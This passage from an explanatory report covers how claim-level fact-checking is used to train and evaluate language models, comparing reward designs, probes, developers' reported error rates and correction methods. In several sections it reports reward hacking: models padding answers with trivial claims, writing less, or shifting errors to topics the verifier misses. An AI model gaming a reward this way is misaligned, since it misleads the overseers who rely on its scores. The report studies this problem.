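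A simpler approach is to check whole sentences first and split only those that fail. With 100 sentences of four claims each, checking every claim separately takes 400 checks. If the first pass rejects 20 sentences, splitting only those brings the total to 180. This still locates the errors in the rejected sentences, but it misses any error in a sentence that the first pass accepts. When a missed error would have serious consequences, it is safer to check every claim separately and then have a verifier read the full text for mistakes in order, cause and emphasis.

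## Training experiments that use the claim labels

When a verifier's verdicts are used to train a model, its missed errors and false alarms can influence everything the model writes afterwards, whereas a wrong verdict in an audit of finished text affects only one claim. Several groups have trained models this way, and most report large drops in measured error rates. It is harder to tell how much more accurate the models became, because a model can also raise its score by exploiting the way the verifier counts.

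### From verdicts to a training signal

The simplest way to use the verdicts is to choose fine-tuning examples. A program samples several responses to each question, checks their claims, and fine-tunes the subject model on the response with the highest factual precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, with ten responses to each of 3,000 questions. The chosen response may still contain false claims, which fine-tuning then teaches the model too.

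*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) pairs a better response with a worse one. For a question $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting version. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

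Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the pair with the widest gap in precision from each set of ten responses. They kept the pair only if the gap was more than 10 percentage points and the responses differed in length by no more than 10%. Without the length rule, the response with higher precision would tend to be shorter, because leaving out false statements shortens a text, and the model might learn only to write less.

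Both methods train on responses collected in advance. In *online reinforcement learning*, the model writes new responses throughout training and the verifier scores each one. The experiments below use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Most also use a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

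Scoring has to be fast because the verifier runs throughout training. VeriScore, the claim-checking method of Song and colleagues, took about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

### Two rewards for the same text

Their reward has terms for precision, detail and relevance. If a response contains $T$ claims, of which the search results support $F$, the reward is

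$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the response to the reference model's}]$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rises with the number of supported claims, but each additional claim adds less. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model ranks the response above one from the reference model. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

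For a text with 19 of 20 claims supported, the first term is 19/21, or 0.905. With natural logarithms and an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.1, the second term is 0.300. The total is about 1.20, plus $\mu$ if the judge prefers the response.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose an all-or-nothing alternative, the *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (Binary RAR):

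$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 0 if the documents contradict any claim in a response and 1 otherwise. A response with 19 supported claims therefore scores 0 if the documents contradict the twentieth, but 1 if they don't mention it. The verifier compares the whole response with the documents in one pass instead of splitting the response into claims, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

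The next table compares the two rewards for several versions of the text, leaving out the relevance term and assuming that the documents contradict the false claim.

| Version of the text | Supported claims | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Error corrected | 20 of 20 | 1.26 | 1 |
| False claim deleted | 19 of 19 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Original with 20 true but trivial claims added | 39 of 40 | 1.32 | 0 |
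| One true claim and nothing else | 1 of 1 | 0.57 | 1 |

With these weights, padding the text raises the continuous reward by 0.12, while correcting the error raises it by 0.05. If padding makes the judge prefer the reference response, the reward falls by $\mu$, so the relevance term prevents padding only if $\mu$ exceeds about 0.12.

Binary RAR does not reward padding, but a one-claim answer can still earn full marks. If each of a model's claims has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, and one with 10 claims 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours responses with fewer claims, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

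### Reinforcement learning with the two rewards

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 questions to reason about facts before answering. On six tests of long answers, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more supported claims. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's more than half the time. The researchers used their faster version of VeriScore only for training and scored the six tests with the original, but this is a weak safeguard because both versions use the same method and may wrongly accept the same claims.

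Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small reasoning models from Alibaba, on questions from real chatbot conversations. They saved up to ten web pages for each question in advance, and the larger Qwen3-32B checked responses against those pages. In the long-answer tests, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 judged them. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, in which a model judges how well answers follow instructions, is one of the ten skill tests.

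| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual response | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
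| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning on the best responses barely helped. Training on a general quality judge's scores made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

On long answers, the two factual rewards, binary RAR and VeriScore, gave similar results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Binary RAR's advantage was larger for Qwen3-4B. Training with binary RAR lowered that model's share of unsupported claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while training with VeriScore lowered it to 46.9%.

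The effect on other skills is harder to interpret. Chen, Asai and colleagues ended a training run if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so the stopping rule helped to preserve the skills in the table. The rule evidently didn't protect the VeriScore model, which still lost 23% on AlpacaEval. Some loss of answer quality would be expected if their version of the VeriScore reward also lacked the terms for detail and relevance.

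In the biographies, Binary RAR's improvement came from the model making fewer unsupported claims, about 16 fewer per biography. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The model behaved similarly on short questions. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the trained model answered "I don't know" 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and the published rates imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, so the model had learned few if any new facts. It had become much better at declining to answer questions it was likely to get wrong.

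### Checking the facts in advance

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for evidence before training, because searching during training is slow. They sample eight responses to each question from the starting model, extract the claims, and check them against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small *truthfulness model*, which scores new claims without looking anything up.

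During reinforcement learning, a program compares each response with the checklist. If $c$ items match the response, $x$ contradict it and $m$ are missing from it, then

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+x+m} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+x}$$

A third reward, for truthfulness, is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to the response's claims. It covers statements that aren't on the checklist. Smaller rewards encourage readable answers of reasonable length. Scoring took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for the method of Min and colleagues. The faster scoring first required 20 hours of preparation, which later runs can reuse.

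Li, Wang and colleagues varied the weights of the three rewards while training Qwen2.5-14B. The first results column in the next table shows factual precision on biographies. The recall and precision columns come from LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. The last column comes from LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers.

| Reward | Biography precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
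|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half and the judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The mixed reward improved precision while keeping recall at its original level.

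The starting model in this table had not been trained to follow instructions, so the gains probably look larger than they would for a finished chatbot. With the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B as the starting model, biography precision rose only from 61.1% to 65.0%. The main gain was in coverage, with recall on LongFact rising from 0.41 to 0.69.

Li, Wang and colleagues describe the method as aligning a model with its own knowledge. The model produced all the claims in the checklist, but the labels marking them true or false came from Wikipedia.

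### Higher scores without more accuracy

The truthfulness-only result is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The easiest way to do this is to write fewer claims. Binary RAR had the same problem when the KL penalty was 0.001, and the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 restored the quality of the answers. The main 8-billion-parameter model used the lower value, so the right setting evidently varies between models.

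A reward for the number of claims also helps by raising recall, but precision then improves less. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a version of their 14-billion-parameter model on precision alone. Its LongWiki precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but its recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47. When they added a reward for the number of claims, recall was 0.62 and precision was 0.57.

Rewarding a model for making more claims can lead it to add safe but useless ones. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The team added the relevance term to stop this, and the judge's preference for the trained model suggests it worked, at least on average. Chen, Asai and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their VeriScore-trained model, which tended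 to write general statements that were trivially true.

The same researchers also tried rewarding the model for the share of its claims that the documents didn't contradict. The model began adding correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Under the all-or-nothing reward, extra true statements can't make up for a false one, so a model gains nothing by adding them.

A model can also repeat a correct claim in different words. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes countermeasures in a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The company's previous model had learned to add rare clinical details to earn points for completeness, which increased the risk of invented ones. For the new model, an extractor splits each response into claims and a search agent checks them against sources such as clinical guidelines. A program then groups claims with similar meanings and keeps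 one claim $k$ from each group. The factual reward is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[k \text{ is refuted or uncertain}]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the response. With 19 of 20 claims supported and equal weights, $R_{\text{fact}}$ is −0.05, and rewording the supported claims leaves it unchanged.

The Baichuan team intends the weights to make errors in core statements count more than errors in marginal ones. The weights seem unlikely to prevent padding with new trivial claims, because a trivial claim closely resembles the sentence that contains it and so receives a high weight. Adding 20 such claims would halve the penalty to about −0.025.

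The team was also concerned that a strict penalty would make the model too cautious to learn difficult reasoning. They therefore combine $R_{\text{fact}}$ with a score $R_{\text{task}}$ for the medical quality of the answer,

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) \cdot R_{\text{fact}}$$

where $\lambda$ is close to 0 when $R_{\text{task}}$ is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. At 0.85, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a response with 19 of 20 claims supported gets 0.825.

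This arrangement can penalize improvement on the task. If half of a response's claims are false, raising its task score from 0.75 to 0.95 lowers its reward from about 0.75 to about 0.45. The problem is much smaller when few claims are false.

Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The team also reports leading results on its own hallucination test. Training had many other parts, including distillation from several specialist models and separate rewards for diagnosis, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the factual reward.

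The hardest form of reward hacking to detect involves false claims that the verifier accepts. Suppose a model writes 20 claims and 10 are false. If the false ones concern well-documented subjects and the verifier catches 95% of them, measured precision averages 52.5%. If they instead concern obscure subjects, where the verifier catches only half, measured precision averages 75%, although just as many claims are false. Training can cause this shift without the model planning it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

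Chen, Asai and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the all-or-nothing verdict with a factuality rating from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in the style that the verifier tended to rate highly. A yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for this, but the verifier can still accept false claims. For their main results, they tested with a different verifier and counted unsupported claims as errors. Using a different verifier provides some protection, but different models often accept the same false statements, so human labels before and after training would be a stronger test.

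Baichuan's verifier may introduce errors. To save time, it reuses an earlier verdict when a new claim has nearly the same meaning, which helped cut search requests by about 85%. The team acknowledges that claims with slightly different drug dosages can look equivalent. It relies on grouping similar claims to reduce this problem, but the grouping also depends on similarity and could put claims with different dosages together.

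### Labels on the model's reasoning

The rewards described so far give one score to a whole response. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, instead label each step of the model's reasoning. They use VeriScore to find the share of supported claims in each step, then mark the step "reliable" or "unreliable" according to a threshold. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step. The subject model then learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

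They trained models on 5,000 questions and compared the results with their own runs of the two reinforcement learning methods. Scores are averages over five tests and combine precision with recall, as in Song and colleagues' measure.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
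| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Reliability labels, then learning from Qwen3-14B | 66.1 | 70.6 | | |

In tests by Luo and colleagues, the two reinforcement learning methods had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen models, which conflicts with the large gains that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for the same models. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the conflict. In the earlier experiment, biographies kept nearly all their correct claims and lost three quarters of their unsupported ones, so a combined score should have risen too. If a good biography should contain 20 correct claims, the published averages imply that the combined score rose from about 35 to 51. Qwen3-8B's biography score in the tests by Luo and colleagues went from 39.9 to 40.1.

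Luo and colleagues may have trained on different questions or with less suitable settings. Researchers also tend to spend more effort tuning their own method than a rival's, and each paper reports the best results for its own method. The size of each method's effect is uncertain until an independent group compares them.

The researchers also tested the labels and the rewritten answers separately on Qwen3-14B. Training on labelled reasoning with the original answers raised the average score only slightly, from the untrained model's 67.5 to about 68.0. Training on rewritten answers without the labels gave 69.7, and using both gave 73.1. Labelling unreliable steps evidently helps little unless the model also learns to leave them out of its answer.

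The trained models used their labels. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. Without these changes, the trained Qwen models wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter than before training.

Giving the model documents to read improved biographies much more than any of this training did. Documents raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 84.4, while training with the reliability labels raised it to 49.7. A document can supply the correct claim, so the model doesn't have to just omit a doubtful one, as training can teach it to do.

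### Training a model to check its own answers

After this kind of training, a model labels its reasoning without outside help. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, go further and teach a model to question its own answers. Their method, VeriFY, is for short factual questions. Suppose the question is which element, besides radium, Marie Curie's 1911 prize was for, and the model answers "uranium". The training example then continues as follows:

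1. A larger model writes a related question, such as which two elements Curie discovered.
2. The subject model answers it without seeing its first answer.
3. The subject model answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in view.
4. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with a refusal.

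After training, the subject model writes the whole sequence itself. The researchers had to prevent it from also learning the false answers in these examples. They used what they call *loss masking*, leaving those answers in the text but excluding them from the training loss, so the model learned to respond to a false answer without learning to produce it.

The roughly 87,600 training questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. The next table shows results on held-out TriviaQA questions for the version that masks everything up to the last false answer. The last two columns instead show results for untrained models that refuse to answer when repeated samples disagree.

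| Model | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after VeriFY | Wrong after VeriFY | Correct, comparing samples | Wrong, comparing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% | 22.0% | 74.7% | 10.0% | 74.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8% | 23.1% | 70.9% | 7.2% | 72.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 32.2% | 61.1% | 10.5% | 54.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 14.8% | 75.8% | 9.7% | 58.4% | 2.1% |

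The benefit varies widely between models. Gemma-2-9B avoided about five wrong answers for every correct answer it lost, while Llama-3.1-8B avoided little more than one for every correct answer lost. For Gemma-2-9B, comparing samples worked almost as well without training, but it requires several responses per question.

VeriFY's training signal comes almost entirely from outside the subject model. Reference answers determine whether the subject model's first and second answers are right, and two larger models judge its answers to the related questions. A larger model also writes those questions and decides whether the answers agree.

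Altinisik and colleagues also use the reference answers to choose which examples to keep. They keep an example if the first answer is right and the second agrees with it, or if the first is wrong and the second disagrees. They discard it if the model gives the same wrong answer twice. This avoids teaching the model to treat a wrong answer as reliable because it is consistent, but it also removes the clearest cases of false belief and focuses the training on mistakes that a second question can expose.

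The skill transferred only partly to new questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 44% to 54%.

Examples made with one family of models didn't work for another. After training on Gemma-2-9B's examples, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 0.3% of questions, and 69% of its answers were right, compared with 68% before training and 85% after training on its own examples. A model seems to need examples of its own mistakes to learn when its answers are unreliable.

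### Detectors trained on the model's activations

A detector can also read the subject model's internal state without making it write anything more. Obeso and colleagues train *probes*, small classifiers that take the model's activations, or hidden states, and estimate whether each token belongs to a false entity. For a token $i$ with activations $\mathbf{h}_i$, their linear probe calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

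where training sets only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can flag a doubtful name or date as the model writes it.

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe to detect false entities in a model's long answers, using labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each name, date and citation. They counted an entity as false if Claude found no support for it or too little information to decide. Once trained, the probe needs neither a search engine nor a second model, but it learned the difference between true and false entities from Claude's verdicts.

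On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe gave a randomly chosen false entity a higher score than a correct one 87% of the time. A version that also slightly adjusts Llama's weights reached 90%. Semantic entropy, which requires repeated sampling, reached 71%. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes and small neural networks on Qwen2.5-7B, again with labels from Claude 4 Sonnet and web search. Both the linear probes and the neural networks did better than measures of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

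These figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, which are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. At these rates, if one in five entities were false, only about 56% of the entities labelled false would actually be false.

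A probe can still learn from labels that contain mistakes if the mistakes are random. But correct claims about obscure subjects are harder to confirm by searching, so the probe may partly learn to detect obscurity instead of falsehood. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, where obscure names matter much less, so obscurity can't fully explain their performance.

Unlike VeriFY's examples, the labelled texts transfer well between models. Probes trained on one model's activations could detect false entities in text written by other models, so a group with limited funds can reuse labels that another group paid for. The kind of text matters more than which model wrote it. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones.

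A probe can separate true claims from false ones only if the model's activations differ between the two. GPT-4 twice stated falsely that Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth. If it represented that claim in the same way as a true one, a probe could not have detected the error.

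## Use in working systems

Developers also use claim checking to measure how often their finished products are wrong. Some of the most detailed published figures are in OpenAI's *system cards*, the safety reports it releases with new models.

### Developers' own error rates

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave models with web access prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from the responses and checked them for minor and major errors. The rates below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

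| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These averages imply roughly 0.3 wrong claims per response for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 1.1 for o3. The number of correct claims fell only slightly, so shorter answers can't be the main reason for the lower error rate.

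To test the grader, people independently judged claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and reports that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. On 100 typical claims by o3, people would disagree with the grader about 25, but the grader would mark only about 13 as wrong. At most 13 of the disagreements could therefore be errors that only the grader found. In the other 12 or more, a person would have rejected a claim that the grader accepted. The sample probably contained more errors than ordinary responses do, but OpenAI doesn't describe it.

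OpenAI's account of the test also omits the name of the grading model, the number of conversations, and the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Without those two rates, readers can't work out how far 4.5% is from the true figure. The comparison between models is probably more reliable, because the same grader judged all four.

OpenAI gave more detail about a second test, which used public prompts from LongFact and from the biography study by Min and colleagues. One instance of o3 listed the claims in each response that were relevant to the prompt. Another instance received them in batches of ten, with the prompt and the full response, and used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the two models could browse when answering. Because o3 graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's, it may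 have accepted some of its own mistakes, which would make the real gap wider.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On representative conversations, the model's reasoning version did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also looked separately at prompts in business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. With browsing, its error rate was below 1% in all five areas.

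For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI changed the test to use conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and reported only changes relative to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, this means at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims in these conversations were wrong, because otherwise GPT-5.5 would be right more than 100% of the time. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%.

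Responses containing an error became only 3% less common, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Suppose the older model writes ten claims per response, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, about 65% of its responses contain at least one error. A newer model that writes 12 or 13 claims, each with a 7.7% chance of being wrong, would have errors in 62% to 65% of its responses, so a reader who needs the whole answer to be right would notice little difference.

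The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that the test should slightly favour any new model, because it consists of conversations in which earlier models failed. The advantage would be largest if OpenAI compared the new model's answers with the original flagged answers. If the older model answered the prompts again, it would avoid some of its random errors, and the selection would disadvantage it mainly on errors it tends to repeat.

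OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, does not give a claim-level rate. OpenAI again used flagged conversations, but measured whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. The second measure has the advantage that a person, not a grader, identified the error, although users can flag only what they notice and must sometimes be mistaken.

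OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures. On difficult conversations, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, and was less likely to repeat flagged errors. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than those in ordinary use, so they don't measure what share of Astra's claims is wrong in typical conversations.

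### Why the rates rarely compare

A model's error rate can change several times over depending on the questions it is asked. GPT-5 with browsing got 0.8% of claims wrong on LongFact questions about people or places, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. Its reasoning version, also with browsing, got 4.5% wrong on representative ChatGPT conversations. Without web access, the same version answered 40% of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrongly. OpenAI reported all these results in the same month.

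The people who build a benchmark decide how often each kind of question appears, so a benchmark score can't replace the figure from real conversations, where each kind of question counts as often as users ask it. Outsiders can't reproduce that figure, but they can rerun the LongFact test, because its prompts and OpenAI's grading instructions are public.

Tests also differ in how they treat questions that a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5's small reasoning model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors. A claim-level test doesn't count statements that a model declines to make.

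Developers also count different things. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1% of a test called 100Q-Hard and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. That 27% is a share of questions chosen to be hard, whereas OpenAI's 4.5% is a share of all the claims in ordinary responses, so comparing them doesn't show which company's model is more accurate.

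Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. OpenAI published most of its GPT-5.2 rates only in charts, which AIgazine, a news site, reads as 0.8% of claims for GPT-5.2 and 1.1% for GPT-5, both in their reasoning versions. If that reading is right, GPT-5's rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1% between August and December, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A grader that listed many more claims per response could produce this pattern, because the extra claims would mostly be correct. OpenAI may also have tested a later version of the model or different conversations. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns against comparing scores on its safety tests between cards, because graders and datasets change, and the same caution seems necessary here.

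### Correcting the false claims

A system can also use the verdicts to repair an answer before a user reads it. Elicit tested this in 2023 on summaries of several academic papers. A verifier checked each claim, and a program combined the claims it found false and the reasoning behind those verdicts into a single critique. The model then revised its summary. If the verifier found no false claims, the summary stayed as it was. This rule helps protect correct summaries, because Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct themselves often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

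| Model | Errors per summary before | Errors per summary after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | −21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −45% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | −39% |

When GPT-4 instead criticized its own summary and revised it, errors rose by 37%. Checking each claim separately evidently made the criticism more useful. But if errors occur independently, an average of 0.46 errors per summary means that about 37% of summaries still contain at least one, compared with 57% before correction.

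In a small human check, reviewers initially missed over half of the real errors and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. GPT-4 overestimated the number of errors by about 50%, so at least about a third of the claims it flagged were correct, and the model would have received instructions to change them. The error counts before and after correction also seem to rely on automatic verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from revisions that satisfied the verifier without making the summary more accurate.

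Elicit found that critiques needed a strong model, but a weaker one could write and revise the summaries. A company could therefore pay for a strong model as the verifier and use a cheaper one for the other steps.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) repeats the cycle of checking and revising. Its verifier, FactReasoner, gives each claim a probability of being true. A claim counts as false if the probability is below 0.5, and as unverified if it is exactly 0.5, which happens when no passage bears on it. The revising model receives the false and unverified claims, along with the passages connected to the false ones. It corrects the false claims where it can and removes the unverified ones.

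The system then checks the new version and keeps it only if its factual precision has risen. It stops when precision reaches a chosen threshold or no longer improves. In the researchers' example, one revision raises precision from 0.42 to 0.93, with one false claim left. That implies about 14 claims in total, so the five shown must be only some of them.

The stopping rule has the same weakness as training on a verifier's scores. If a revision replaces an error that the verifier catches with one that it misses, measured precision rises and the system keeps the new error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that their method improves precision more than earlier correction methods, but FactReasoner also scores those tests, so the results can't rule out that some of the improvement comes from such replacements.

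They also built VELI5, a dataset of 17,522 questions and answers for testing and training correctors. The questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half the answers are the highest-voted human replies, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate mistakes. FactCorrector produced the reference corrections, so another corrector may score lower for fixing an error that FactCorrector missed. Another of their test sets avoids this problem by using 100 claims that the researchers assume to be true, so any change of meaning is a mistake. Each claim is paired with both supporting and conflicting passages.

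### Removing doubtful claims

Deleting a doubtful claim is simpler than correcting it and, under certain assumptions, comes with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this method, called *conformal factuality*, in 2024. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies it to systems that search several times before answering, using the results of each search to write the next query.

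The program first splits an answer into claims and scores each one. For a question $x$, a claim $c$ and retrieved documents $D$, the score is

$$R(c) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{d \in D}\ \text{sim}(x,d)\,\text{sim}(c,d)\right)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how close two texts are in meaning. A claim scores highly if some document closely resembles both the question and the claim.

Next, the program uses *calibration* answers, whose claims already have labels, to set a threshold. For each one, it finds the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim. Suppose the Curie justification is one of these answers, and the false claim about uranium scores 0.7 because it closely resembles a page about the 1911 prize. The threshold for this answer has to be just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim about her birthplace if that claim scores 0.4.

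With $n$ calibration answers and a tolerated failure rate of $\alpha$, the program sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 answers and a target of 90%, $k$ is 28. At 95%, it is 30, so the single most demanding calibration answer sets the threshold. The program then removes every claim below that threshold from new answers, without needing labels for them.

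For a new question, the probability that all the remaining claims are supported is guaranteed to be at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the new answer has its own lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 31 positions among the calibration thresholds. It is therefore no higher than the 30th in 30 cases out of 31, or about 97% of the time.

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. If the calibration questions are trivia and a user asks about tax law, the guarantee does not apply. It also holds only on average over questions, so a system could meet a 95% target while failing often on one topic.

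The other assumption is that the labels are correct. In these experiments, the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini, wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims. If it accepted a false claim despite seeing the reference answer, that claim counts as supported under the guarantee.

The researchers tested both models on three sets of 60 questions, using half of each set for calibration. At a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of filtered answers contained only supported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% of unfiltered ones. The filter achieved this by keeping only 4% to 31% of claims, which left between 49% and 90% of answers empty.

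An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. In the worst of the six combinations of model and question set, only 9.7% of answers had any text left after filtering. All the failures must be among these answers, and failures made up 2.8% to 4.2% of all answers, according to the published ranges. So between 29% and 43% of the answers that a user would see still contained an unsupported claim. Without the filter, the rate was 24% to 44% across the six combinations, so the filter may have done little for those users. In the best combination, where 51.4% of answers kept some text, the same calculation gives 5% to 8%.

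The score probably causes much of the loss. It measures whether a claim is on the same topic as a document, so "uranium" scores almost as well as "polonium" against a page about Curie's prize. The guarantee holds for any score, but one that distinguished true claims from false ones would let the filter keep more text.

### Weighting claims by risk

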